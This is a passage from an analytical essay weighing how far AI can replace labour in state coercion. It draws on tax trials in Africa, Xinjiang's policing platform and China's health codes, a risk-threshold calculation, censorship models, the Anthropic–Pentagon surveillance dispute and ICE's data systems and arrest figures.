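Only about a quarter of owners paid at all, and the algorithm did not change that. A separate agency, the treasury, delivers the bills by hand and is responsible for enforcing them, and owners have to go to one of its offices to pay. Of the three trials, this one most clearly separates information from enforcement, because the state learned much more about what people owed but became no better able to make them pay.

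The algorithm also saved labour. Knebelmann and colleagues estimate that the next update of the values would cost about 17 million francs with the algorithm and 60 million with officials. The difference equals almost 9 per cent of what owners paid under the old method. Senegal could use this saving on information work to hire more collectors, but the additional enforcement would not be nearly enough to collect the other 98.5 francs.

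### When inspectors aim better than the algorithm

In another trial in Senegal, tax inspectors chose audits more effectively than an algorithm did. Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, in *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, had inspectors choose half of the country's annual audits and a risk-scoring formula choose the other half. Inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out the audits the formula had picked, and those audits uncovered 47 per cent less evasion. Another version of the paper gives figures of 18 points and 89 per cent, so the size of the shortfall is uncertain, but its direction is the same. The formula's audits were also less cost-effective and, Bachas and colleagues report, did not reduce corruption.

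Knebelmann and colleagues point to a difference in the data behind the two formulas. Theirs was trained on thousands of houses that an expert had already valued. The designers of the audit formula had no comparable record of who had evaded tax, so they relied on international practice for scoring risk. The formulas were also compared with different kinds of officials. Those who valued houses were temporary workers with four days' training, while the audit inspectors were highly skilled.

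AGI would by definition reason about a company's accounts at least as well as a good inspector. That might close the gap in this trial, since the inspectors presumably didn't know for certain which companies were evading tax either. But AGI would need audit results to learn which of its predictions were right, and somebody has to carry out the audits. If inspectors never start an audit, it brings in no money and provides no data to improve later predictions.

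### Longer periods and richer states

The Ghanaian and Congolese trials each covered a single campaign, so they provide little evidence of what happens once taxpayers and collectors have adapted. By 2017, some of Ghana's local governments had used property databases or tax software for nearly nine years on average. Dzansi and colleagues found that these governments collected 78 per cent more tax per person than the others, after adjusting for differences such as income and population. This suggests that the gains can last, but better-run districts were also more likely to buy the technology, so the technology may not have caused the whole difference.

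The tools were also far simpler than AGI. A more capable system could phone each owner on payday, answer objections in the owner's language and arrange for a collector to visit when the owner had cash at home. It might do much better than a map or a formula, but it would help least with owners who can afford the tax and have seen that nobody punishes them for not paying.

Rich countries offer the best evidence that information can replace tax collectors. In *Tax Productivity and Economic Development*, Goyal, Jensens and colleagues (2025) compared 100 countries and found that the richest collect about ten times as much tax per dollar spent on collection as the poorest. Employers and banks in rich countries report people's income to the tax office, and employers usually deduct tax before paying wages, so officials seldom have to collect tax in person. This system depends on large firms that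 keep records and on courts that can punish them, but it shows that a state needs little physical force to collect tax when money moves through institutions it can monitor.

AI can save less money on tax collection where collection already costs little. According to Dzansi and colleagues, the US Internal Revenue Service keeps 99.7 of every 100 dollars it collects after paying its costs, while the average Ghanaian local government keeps about 36 of every 100 cedis after paying its collectors. If AI made American tax collection free, the government would have only 0.3 per cent more to spend. A larger gain would have to come from finding the tax that people evade.

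## Predictive policing and health codes in China

A tax office can collect money through a bank, but police have to send officers to detain someone and then hold him in a cell. China's government has spent heavily on identifying whom to detain. Leaked documents and published budgets let us compare this information work with the physical effort that accompanied it in the western region of Xinjiang.

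### The platform in Xinjiang

About 13 million of Xinjiang's roughly 23 million people are Uyghurs or other Turkic Muslims. In late 2016, after several years of deadly attacks, the government began detaining Muslims there en masse in what it calls training centres. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) cites credible estimates of up to a million detainees. Officials used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police system supplied by a subsidiary of the state-owned military contractor CETC, to help choose many of them.

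Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the phone app that connects officials to the platform and had a security company in Berlin reverse engineer it. The app's code and menus show what information officials had to collect and which people they had to investigate. Human Rights Watch and the company never saw the central system, so they could not tell how it weighed the data.

The platform joins records under each person's identity number. Some come from cameras, checkpoints, the entry gates of housing estates, and devices that pick up the identifying addresses of nearby phones. Others cover parcels, electricity and petrol. Officials type in the rest on home visits, down to a person's height in centimetres. Since 2014 the authorities have sent 200,000 officials and employees of state bodies to visit families regularly, so even gathering the information took many people.

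Human Rights Watch found that much of the platform seems to run on simple if-then rules. For example, if a car's driver is not its registered owner, an official must investigate. The platform also flags people who use unusually large amounts of electricity, leave their home area without permission, or use any of 51 network tools, including WhatsApp.

Two leaked police bulletins give the results of equally simple searches. The Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2017) counts 4,122 people who had opened and closed accounts at least three times with the same identity card. The Command's *Bulletin No. 2* (2017) counts 1,535 people from Xinjiang who had taken foreign nationality and applied for Chinese visas. Once the records are combined, such searches need no AI. Xinjiang is therefore better evidence about combining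 records than about machine prediction.

### One week in June 2017

Between 19 and 25 June 2017, the platform sent officials in four southern prefectures the names of 24,412 "suspicious persons". The Command's *Bulletin No. 14* (2017) gives the results.

| What officials did | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64.2% |
| Could not detain for the time being | 5,508 | 22.6% |
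| Put under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 8.6% |
| Took into criminal detention | 706 | 2.9% |
| No outcome given | 419 | 1.7% |

The Chinese government denies that orders for detention camps exist. Linguists and other experts verified the leaked documents for ICIJ, the journalists' consortium that published them.

The Irish Times' *China Cables* concluded that officials judged almost everyone on the list fit for detention. That is right if it includes the people they could not yet detain, which brings the share to nine in ten. But this share does not measure the platform's accuracy, because no court tested whether the detainees had done or planned anything.

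Another leaked file gives the reasons for individual detentions. Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) analysed this list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu, one of the four prefectures. The platform had flagged one woman for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from her sister's foreign number. Officials gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for about 10 per cent of the detentions, and alleged no violence in those cases. Four in five of that group were on the list because of something a relative had done. Others had repeatedly switched off their phones, or belonged to a generation that officials distrusted.

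Nearly all of these people were false positives if the platform was meant to identify those about to commit violence. But official documents quoted by Human Rights Watch, which include the instruction that those "who ought to be taken, should be taken", support the view that the government wanted to detain everyone it considered untrustworthy, in which case the platform worked as intended.

The bulletin also lists the problems officials had when checking the names. Some people had moved away, and others used phones or identity papers in someone else's name. Some had died, but other people still used their documents. Students and public employees were awkward to detain, and officials could not trace some people at all. Most of these problems were gaps in information, but the Command responded by ordering more work on the ground. It told local forces to enter homes and question residents, and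 told officials to search both where a person had left and where he had gone.

### Police, camps and money

Xinjiang's Party secretary, Chen Quanguo, had arrived from Tibet in August 2016. Adrian Zenz and James Leibold, in the 2017 China Brief article *Chen Quanguo*, counted 90,866 security jobs that Xinjiang advertised in his first year, nearly twelve times as many as in 2009, when there were riots in the regional capital. About 95 per cent of the jobs were for assistant police, mostly to staff some 7,500 new street-corner stations. Each station in Hotan prefecture had six officers, working twelve-hour shifts in groups of three. The Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Policing East Turkistan* conservatively estimates that Xinjiang had 478 police and security posts per 100,000 people in 2017, compared with 212 nationally.

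The new jobs paid about 4,700 yuan a month, so filling all of them would have cost about 5.1 billion yuan a year. Recruits also became harder to find. The authorities filled 86 per cent of the posts in sampled assistant-police recruitment drives in 2016, but only 63 per cent in 2017.

Construction cost even more than wages. China Brief's *China's Domestic Security Spending* reported that Xinjiang's spending on domestic security rose from 30.05 billion yuan in 2016 to 57.95 billion in 2017. In China Brief's *Xinjiang's Re-Education and Securitization Campaign*, Zenz traced nearly 20 billion of the increase to the budget lines that paid for almost all security-related construction. Spending on prisons doubled while spending on the courts fell, which fits mass detention without trial. The camps also needed guards around the clock. A leaked order on how to run them, *China Cables Telegram* (2019),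 required cameras to cover every dormitory and classroom and guards to watch the footage live.

The software seems to have cost far less. In January 2020 Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, had a 281 million yuan contract with the same company for a similar platform. The contract covered only one city and may have excluded many of the cameras, but ten such contracts would equal only about a tenth of the rise in Xinjiang's security spending in 2017.

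An official who had worked with the platform told Human Rights Watch how the number of detainees grew. At first the police arrested people for sharing terrorist videos or joining riots. Later every locality got an arrest quota, and officials began picking up drunkards, people who argued with neighbours and people they thought lazy. When the centres ran out of room, the authorities built more. Combining data had made it easy to produce names, so the number of cells became the limit on detention. The government raised that limit by spending on construction and wages, and AI contributed little to either.

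Nobody can say exactly how much the platform added, because police numbers and data collection grew at the same time. The lack of major attacks afterwards is weak evidence that any of these worked, because Zenz and Leibold date the last major attack to September 2015, almost a year before Chen arrived.

### Red codes and blank paper

China's health codes linked a judgment about a person directly to restrictions on that person. During the "zero-COVID" years, software gave each person a green, yellow or red status based on their estimated risk of infection. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, a change of colour could determine whether someone could travel, enter a public place or leave home. Whoever controlled the door could enforce the restriction by looking at a phone, so nobody had to deliver an order in person.

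In 2022 customers of several rural banks in Henan province lost access to their savings after a corruption scandal. Local officials reportedly turned some depositors' health codes red to stop them travelling to a protest. These red codes were orders presented as medical findings, rather than errors by software that had mistaken healthy people for infected ones.

The Henan case supports the view that information can replace force. To stop the same people by ordinary means, the police would have had to find them or watch the stations. Avoiding that work depended on checks that the state had already set up for the epidemic. The dispute continued, and a protest over the frozen accounts in July 2022 ended in violence.

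That October, a protester hung banners attacking the country's leader from a bridge in Beijing. In November, crowds in several cities held up blank sheets of paper, so censors had no forbidden words to find. On 7 December, the government announced the most sweeping relaxation of COVID rules since the pandemic began. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this "threshold whiplash", in which a state tightens control until the mistakes provoke a backlash, then abruptly loosens control.

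Anastasopoulos and Lian are right about the sequence, but they themselves mention the mounting economic and administrative strain, and prediction errors probably played a small part. The protesters were angry mainly about the lockdowns. A more accurate code would have quarantined fewer healthy people, which might have reduced the anger. The protests are better evidence that surveillance cannot remove a widely shared grievance. Once people were on the streets, the authorities needed officers to deal with them, though they later detained or pressured some participants.

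### The calibration dilemma in numbers

Any system that scores people for risk needs a threshold above which it counts someone as dangerous. If the threshold is too low, the state harasses many harmless people, who may then turn against it, but raising the threshold means missing real opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's "calibration dilemma" and argue that better AI can shift it but not eliminate it. Their first reason is that real opponents are rare.

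Suppose a state searches a population of 1,000,000 for 100 targets, using a system that correctly classifies 99 per cent of targets and 99 per cent of everyone else. It catches 99 targets and wrongly flags 9,999 people. If each check takes ten hours and an officer works 2,000 hours a year, the 10,098 checks take about 50 officer-years. The table shows what happens if the system still catches 99 targets but wrongly flags fewer people.

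| False-positive rate | People wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right | Officer-years of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 1% | 50 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% | 5.5 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 50% | 1 |

Better prediction can therefore save nearly all of the labour spent on these checks, so more computing power helps if it lowers the error rate. But arresting and holding the 99 real targets takes as many officers and cells as before.

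The state could also reach the lowest false-positive rate without a better system, by raising the threshold. It would then miss more targets, and how many depends on how the scores are distributed. Suppose the scores of harmless people and of targets follow two bell curves of equal width. For the system to be right 99 per cent of the time about both groups, the centres of the curves must be 4.65 standard deviations apart. If officials raise the threshold until only 0.01 per cent of harmless people exceed it, they save almost 50 officer-years, but the system catches 82 targets instead of 99.

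To catch 99 targets at that threshold, the system would have to separate the two groups by 6.05 standard deviations. It would still have to trade off missed targets against false alarms, but the rates of both would be small. AI can achieve that separation only if the data contain something that distinguishes the targets so clearly.

The dilemma also depends on a government caring about its mistakes. At ten hours each, checking the 24,412 people on the June 2017 list within a week would have taken about 6,100 officers working full time. Xinjiang's authorities had enough people for that, but they could avoid most of the work by detaining people on weak grounds. False positives did little to limit detentions, though a shortage of cells did until the authorities built more. The health codes were different because their errors could affect anyone in the country.

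More recent cases show labour savings of the kind in the table. *New Chinese surveillance leaves foreigners nowhere to hide* (Zheng) reports a security researcher's description of a test version of a police tracking system in Zhangjiakou, a city near Beijing. The system contained real records of foreign journalists and could show a traveller's train carriage and seat. Police used to send two or three cars to follow reporters in sensitive regions. The researcher says they no longer need to, because they can combine ticket and payment records.

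Police also spend less time watching video. Since 2024, when the minister of public security ordered a move to "predictive" control, local governments have been buying cameras that detect suspicious gatherings and software that finds footage from a typed description, such as a woman in a red hat. According to LB.ua's *Китай оновлює найбільшу у світі систему спостереження за допомогою штучного інтелекту* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times investigation, the upgrades cost 1 to 10 million yuan per district. They are cheap largely because they build on the first generation of cameras, for which the state had already paid about 300 billion yuan in all.

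Equipment can still be a constraint. *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026) found that Tibet, Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong share the same surveillance architecture, and that its suppliers have organised their networks to stay ahead of sanctions and export controls. The study draws on more than 300,000 procurement records, according to *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026).

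### Evasion and false records

Anastasopoulos and Lian's second reason for doubting better AI is that people adapt. ChinaFile's *'Because There Were Cameras, I Didn't Ask Any Questions'* (2020) describes how Vera Zhou, a student from a Muslim minority, got past checkpoints outside her own police precinct by pretending to have forgotten her identity card and acting like a wealthy student from the Han majority. In 2019 she forgot to do this and scanned her card at a shopping mall. An alarm sounded, and guards pulled her aside.

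Police can treat evasion itself as suspicious. Xinjiang's platform flags people who repeatedly switch off their phones or often avoid their own front door. This catches some people who are hiding, but also some whose phone batteries have simply run down. An AGI could learn new slang far faster than a police department can retrain its software today, but it would have few confirmed cases to learn from because real targets are so rare. Adaptation will therefore probably keep error rates well above zero.

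Evading surveillance also hampers the state's opponents, because people who give up phones and messaging find it harder to organise. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, agree that surveillance has made it much harder for Chinese dissidents to organise anonymously. A surveillance system can therefore weaken a movement even if it never identifies the members.

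The third reason is that officials distort the data, as they did in Xinjiang. The official who described the arrest quotas also told Human Rights Watch that he and his colleagues had more checks than they had time to do seriously. If the platform had lost track of a villager, they went to his home and asked whether he had been working in the fields and had not gone anywhere. When he said yes, they recorded that all was well. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares this platform with AI systems in five other countries and finds that careless use by officials can make human oversight worthless under democratic governments too.

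Software can catch some of this. The app records an official's location when he files a report, so his superiors can tell if he never left the office. But his location doesn't show whether he asked a useful question once he reached the right yard. An AGI might notice that the villager's phone had been in another town, but only if the villager had taken it with him.

Records written to satisfy leaders' demands would be harder to correct. When officials fill a quota by calling drunkards extremists, a model trained on their reports learns to label drunkards as extremists. More computing power would only help it fit this false pattern more closely. As with the harvest figures of 1958, the remedy is for leaders to accept reports that contradict them.

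### What a censor's model cannot learn

Censorship is the part of repression that AI can carry out from start to finish, because deleting a post doesn't require anyone to be arrested or detained. Human reviewers once did most of it in China. By 2023 the country had 1.05 billion internet users, and reviewers could no longer read everything, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Large platforms such as WeChat and Weibo therefore turned to AI. This did more than make existing staff more efficient, since no realistic number of reviewers could have done the job.

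Even so, repression may spoil the data that a censor's model needs. *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) describes how Eddie Yang, then a doctoral student at the University of California San Diego, tested this with 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter. Yang obtained the model that a Chinese social media company used to score posts for political sensitivity. This let him approximate how the censors work and examine how well AI recognises dangerous content after learning from posts written under censorship.

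The model was less accurate where there had been more censorship and repression, and its accuracy fell further in times of crisis, Yang writes in the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?*. This is probably because frightened people avoid sensitive subjects, so the training data contain few examples of what they would say if they spoke freely. When a crisis makes them speak out, they use language the model wasn't trained on, just when the government most needs it to work.

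Yang then tried to improve accuracy by adding more posts from the censored service, but even large quantities hardly helped. Adding posts by Chinese-speaking users of Twitter, where the Chinese state could not censor them, improved accuracy significantly. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of data can matter more than the amount.

Yang's study supports a narrower conclusion about AGI than the phrase "fundamental limitation" suggests. Large language models learn from text gathered around the world, so a censor who uses one may already have much of the benefit of the Twitter data. Yang also studied how to recognise forbidden speech, which is easier than finding out what silent people think. As Farrell points out, what Chinese speakers write abroad is only a rough guide to what people in China would say without censorship. Authoritarian governments already run private opinion polls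 and petition systems to learn more. An AGI could analyse the responses, but it could not make frightened people answer honestly.

### Believing in the cameras

Fear also helps the state, because people who think they are being watched may obey without any officer's involvement. Anastasopoulos and Lian compare this to the panopticon, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where one guard could see any inmate at any time. The inmates never know when he is looking, so they have to behave as if he always were. A government that exaggerates what its AI can do may get the same obedience from cameras that nobody monitors.

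There is no obvious limit to how many officer-hours can be saved this way, so this is the best argument that information can replace force. But it only works if people expect to be punished for disobeying. The locked shops in Kananga probably created that expectation, and in Xinjiang people knew about neighbours who had disappeared into the camps. Anastasopoulos and Lian think that abuses such as the red codes in Henan can expose what they call the "panopticon bluff".

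Carrozza and colleagues cite the China Dissent Monitor, a project that counts protests, as evidence that public dissent in China has continued to rise while digital control has grown. They accept that surveillance may prevent some protests, which the count would not include. Surveillance does not remove reasons to protest such as unpaid wages and seized land.

Carrozza and colleagues also stress that much of China's control still depends on neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police. They expect AI to make the largest difference in countries that never built such a network and can now buy ready-made surveillance systems. Those systems would help a government identify its critics and frighten some of them into silence. The government would still have to recruit police and build cells to detain the rest, as the authorities did in Xinjiang.

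## Joining personal records and acting on them in the United States

Officials in Xinjiang gathered much of their data by visiting homes, but the US government can buy much of the equivalent from companies. These companies sell records of where people go, what they read online and whom they associate with, and agencies don't need a warrant to buy them. In early 2026, these records became one of two points of disagreement between the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models.

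### A dispute over lawful data

The Pentagon already used Claude for intelligence analysis and operational planning, and it wanted the right to use the model for anything lawful. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive explained why in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence, but he argued that powerful AI can take purchased records that may be harmless individually and assemble them into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life" automatically and on a huge scale. He wrote that where such surveillance of Americans is legal, it is only because the law has not caught up.

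Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, replied that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, DW reported. *Pentagon’s Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense* (Salcedo, 2026) quotes his other argument, that the Pentagon would not let any company "dictate the terms" of its operational decisions. Parnell's reply did not fully address Amodei's concern, which was the analysis of bought records. That analysis is legal, so a promise to obey the law would not rule it out. Under Secretary Emil Michael addressed the concern more directly on a podcast, complaining that Anthropic "didn't want us to bulk collect public information on people", according to The New American's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute Further Exposes Government Push for Autonomous Weapons and AI Surveillance*, an article hostile to the Pentagon's plans.

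The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who sided with Anthropic, makes the best argument for the government. He thinks the Pentagon could reasonably have refused to buy Claude, because an army cannot depend on a supplier that may cut it off in a disagreement over terms. As an example, he imagines Elon Musk reserving the right to switch off Starlink, his satellite internet service, in any war that Congress had not authorised. But Patel objects to the government's subsequent threat to Anthropic's whole business.

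On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk and told military contractors to cut ties with it, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. The government relied on two statutes, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains, so Anthropic brought two cases. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down one designation as illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism (MeriTalk, *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that Anthropic might alter Claude to block tasks the Pentagon considers authorised,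 according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court probably will. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Both cases concern how the government may treat a supplier, and neither settles whether it may use AI to analyse the records it buys. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon did not explicitly prohibit such analysis, according to Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026).

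### The price of watching everyone

For decades a shortage of staff protected people's records at least as well as the law did. In the early 1970s a US government committee worried that computers could combine scattered records into a dossier on anyone, but it found that no technical structure existed for doing so. Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI State is a Surveillance State*, recounts how its work led to the Privacy Act of 1974, which restricts the sharing of records between agencies. Patel stresses the practical side. In his view the Constitution does not protect data that people hand to a bank, phone company or email provider, and they have kept their privacy mainly because no agency had enough people to go through it all. (He overstates the law a little. Since 2018 the police have generally needed a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company.)

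Patel puts the number of security cameras in the United States at 100 million. Watching them around the clock, with one person per feed and each person working 2,000 hours a year, would take 438 million people, more than the country's population. If each person could watch ten feeds at once, it would take 44 million people. At $40,000 each, they would cost about $1.75 trillion a year.

Patel's estimate for AI has four steps:

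- A model looks at one frame every ten seconds, or about 3.15 million frames per camera per year.
- Each frame takes 1,000 tokens, the units in which a model reads its input, so a camera produces 3.15 billion tokens a year.
- A fairly good open-source model costs 10 cents per million tokens, so each camera costs about $315 a year.
- For 100 million cameras, the total is $31.5 billion, which Patel rounds to $30 billion.

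The total moves in proportion to each assumption, and some of them could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

| Assumption changed | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| None | $31.5 billion |
| One frame every second | $315 billion |
| One frame every minute | $5.3 billion |
| $1 per million tokens | $315 billion |
| 1 cent per million tokens | $3.2 billion |
| 10 million cameras | $3.2 billion |

At one frame every ten seconds, a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 140 metres between frames, so many cameras would miss it. The estimate also leaves out the cost of the model's written notes and of getting the pictures. Shops and households own many of the cameras and keep the footage on their own recorders. Because the government would be buying 10 billion tokens every second, which takes many chips and a lot of electricity, the price quoted to ordinary customers might not hold.

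Even at ten times Patel's figure, though, the AI would cost less than a fifth as much as the human watchers. He expects the price of a given level of ability to fall tenfold each year, which would bring his estimate down to $3 billion after one year and $300 million after two. Even if prices fall more slowly, his main point holds that AI can remove the shortage of analysts, which has protected people without anyone having to write that protection into law.

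Someone still has to act on what the cameras show. They would produce 864 billion frames a day, so a model that gave one false alert per million frames would give 864,000 a day. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that finds and deports people living in the country illegally, made about 1,640 arrests a day in its busiest month.

### What ICE can see

ICE is a good test because since 2025 it has gained both new data systems and a lot of money. In April 2025 it hired Palantir, a data analysis company, to build ImmigrationOS. According to the contract notice, ICE's *Investigative Case Management* (2025), the system is for choosing whom to arrest, tracking people who leave the country on their own, and managing each case from identification to removal. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that ICE paid $30 million and held no competition, citing urgent need. ExecutiveGov's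 *Palantir Lands ICE Contract for ImmigrationOS Support* reports that ICE renewed the contract that September, when its deportation branch was already using the system.

Palantir also supplies ELITE, an app that officers use in the field. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) describes how the app maps possible targets, compiles a dossier on each and scores how likely an address is to be current. Officers have testified that they also use it to find "target rich" areas. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, describes ELITE more modestly, as a tool that standardises addresses and should not be the main basis for decisions with legal effect. *ICE rastrea a inmigrantes con ELITE, la app de Palantir* (La Opinión, 2026) reports that the app's user guide lists about a dozen sources, including criminal, immigration and court records.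 Some of the data concern US citizens. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project also lists ICE contracts for Clearview AI's face recognition and Paragon's spyware.

Loftus (2026) reported in *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* that recruits could use ELITE before passing their background checks. A deportation officer said it is one of the first apps new officers get, so that they can start work. This is probably the best argument that the data matters, because a recruit with a map of scored addresses can knock on doors in the first week without an experienced officer's knowledge of the district and its informants.

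ICE has also collected more data than it can check. Biometric Update's *ICE voter data, nonprofit investigations expose expansive surveillance machinery* reports, from internal documents, that the agency's investigations branch had taken in about 99 million voter records by late May 2026. The branch had opened 418 voter-fraud cases, but the documents do not show whether any of them came from analysing those records. Palantir says nobody has ever put voter data into ELITE. In a separate project, the branch selected 26,563 records derived from the immigration service for closer screening. By 1 June it had processed 2,290 and sent 1,586 leads to field offices, leaving 24,273 records to process. A better AI might clear that backlog in an afternoon, but if the same share of records produced leads, field offices would receive nearly 17,000 more, each of which needs an officer.

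### What set the pace

On 12 November 2026 DHS announced that ICE had made more than 491,000 arrests and 483,200 deportations in the fiscal year that ended on 30 September. Newsroom America's *ICE Sets Record With 483,200 Deportations and 491,000 Arrests* (2026) reproduces the announcement, which gives 50,925 arrests for August, the highest monthly total on record. DHS counted 442,640 deportations in the previous fiscal year and about 271,000 in the year before that.

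These figures are more reliable for the direction of change than for exact totals. For fiscal year 2025, Migration Policy Institute's *A New Era of Immigration Enforcement Unfolds in the U.S. Interior* estimates about 340,000 ICE deportations and USAFacts' *Immigration enforcement* gives 320,000, both far below the official count. DHS has largely stopped publishing the detailed data that would explain the gap. Marc Rosenblum, who used to oversee the department's statistics, nevertheless accepts that arrests are at a record. In KJZZ's *ICE reports record-high immigration arrests and deportations* (2026), he attributes this to record resources, a doubling of staff and help from other law enforcement agencies, and does not mention software.

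In *One Year of Immigration Enforcement Under the Second Trump Administration*, Blair and Hausman (2026) used individual records that ICE released after a lawsuit. They compared January 2026 with the second half of 2024 and counted only people ICE arrested inside the country, not at the border.

| | Change |
|---|---|
| Arrests leading to detention | 4.4 times as many |
| Arrests outside jails and prisons | 11 times as many |
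| Beds holding people arrested inside the country | from about 14,000 to 57,000 |
| Chance of deportation within 60 days of detention | from 56% to 63% |
| Deportations | 5 times as many |

More arrests and a higher chance of deportation together account for nearly all of the fivefold rise (4.4 × 63/56 = 4.95). Both depended on detention beds, because ICE needs beds to hold more people and to hold them until their removal. New and reopened large centres supplied less than a quarter of the extra space. Most of it came from fuller use of existing facilities, where a fall in border arrests had freed many beds.

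Congress paid for much of the rest. A July 2025 law gave ICE an extra $75 billion, with $45 billion for detention and nearly $30 billion for arrests, transport, deportations and staff, according to CBS News' *ICE deportations and arrests hit record high as Trump faces reckoning*. The first ImmigrationOS contract cost about a thousandth of that nearly $30 billion.

A budget standoff in 2026 gives a rough test of how the money affected arrests. Arrests fell by 12 to 16 per cent during a 76-day partial shutdown that affected DHS and rose by 40 per cent once funding returned, according to figures from Tom Homan, the White House official in charge of border policy, in *ICE Arrests Surged to Record Levels in June* (2026). ICE presumably had the same software throughout. But Homan had an interest in blaming the shutdown, and Blair and Hausman found that street arrests also fell in February and early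 March, after federal officers killed two people in Minneapolis and the administration wound down its operation there.

The number of people ICE can detain in a year depends on how many beds it has and how long each person stays. ICE booked 43,138 people into detention in June 2026 and held 65,765 on 11 July, according to TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University that tracks immigration records. If those numbers were steady, the average stay was about 46 days. *Revelations from the ICE FY 2027 Budget Overview* (Arthur, 2026) reports that ICE's budget request calls for a million deportations a year. With stays of 46 days, that would take about 125,000 beds, even if every detainee were deported.

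ICE plans to have 100,000 detention beds. Migration Policy Institute's *ICE’s Fast-Growing Detention Network Faces Scrutiny amid Record Deaths and Alleged Waste* reports that ICE met local opposition when it tried to turn warehouses into detention centres, and that it has abandoned many of these projects. With 100,000 beds, it could still move a million people a year through detention if it cut the average stay to about 37 days. AI could help shorten stays by preparing case files, booking flights and catching missing papers early. This would ease the limit on beds substantially, but each detainee would still need a seat on a plane and a country willing to admit them.

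People must have been leaving ICE detention faster by July 2026 than in January. The number held fell from about 70,000 to about 66,000, even though the number arrested and detained rose from nearly 1,000 a day to about 1,300. The sources count arrests somewhat differently. Many detainees were giving up and agreeing to leave. TRAC's analysis of case records, reported by CBS News, found that only 63 per cent of deportations in July and August were formal removals. The rest were voluntary departures and returns.

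The government had already found a way around the courts, which looked like the tightest limit. USAFacts counted 3.8 million pending immigration cases in 2025. That July, ICE adopted a policy that denies release on bond to most people who entered illegally. Among detainees with no conviction and no earlier removal order, the share released within 60 days fell from 35 to 7 per cent. Blair and Hausman found that voluntary departures and returns rose 28-fold, and they think many detainees abandoned their cases to avoid more time in detention, which meant the government no longer needed to try them. The policy relied on a new interpretation of the law and on detention beds, and it may not last, because the Supreme Court has agreed to review it.

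DHS counted nearly 475,000 administrative arrests (those for civil immigration violations) in fiscal year 2026, against an average of about 142,000 a year in the three years before Trump returned to office. Arrests rose 3.3-fold while staff doubled, so each employee accounted for about 1.7 times as many. Data systems such as ELITE may explain part of the increase, but so may help from other agencies, the decision to stop giving priority to people with criminal convictions, and arrests at immigration courts and ICE check-ins, where officers don't have to find the person first.

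The pattern of arrests is evidence against better targeting as the main explanation for their increase. ICE's notice for ImmigrationOS prioritised violent criminals, gang affiliates and people who overstay visas. By January 2026, arrests of people with violent convictions had risen by 37 per cent, while arrests of people with no conviction had risen almost ninefold. Perhaps managers simply wanted more arrests, and a map of "target rich" areas may have worked well for that. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues point out that the public record does not show how accurate ELITE is or what part it plays in arrests.

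CBS News reports that ICE's managers have since asked for about 19,000 arrests a week, 65 per cent above the August record. If the numbers of officers and beds stay the same, arrests over the coming months will show how much of that increase better data can produce.

### Recruits who were never police officers

ICE also used AI to hire the officers it lacked, and this partly backfired. It had orders to recruit 10,000 people by the end of 2025. Recruits with law enforcement experience needed only four weeks of online training, while the others needed an eight-week in-person course at a federal academy in Georgia. ICE used an AI tool to sort applicants into these two groups based on their résumés.

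Two sources told NBC News that ICE's AI tool put recruits with no police background on the short training course, according to The Independent's *AI error pushed new ICE agents into the field without proper training*. Police1 reports that the tool had matched words such as "officer", which many people outside policing also have on their résumés. ICE sent some of these recruits to field offices before anyone noticed the error. Gizmodo's *AI Tool Reportedly Sent ICE Recruits Into the Field Without Proper Training* notes that nobody has said how many. The story rests on unnamed sources, though the mistake they describe is ordinary.

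A modern language model would probably not misclassify a compliance officer as a police officer, so this kind of error should become rarer. The training is harder to speed up, because an untrained recruit still needed eight weeks, an instructor and a place at the academy, however the tool classified them.

### Control without arrest

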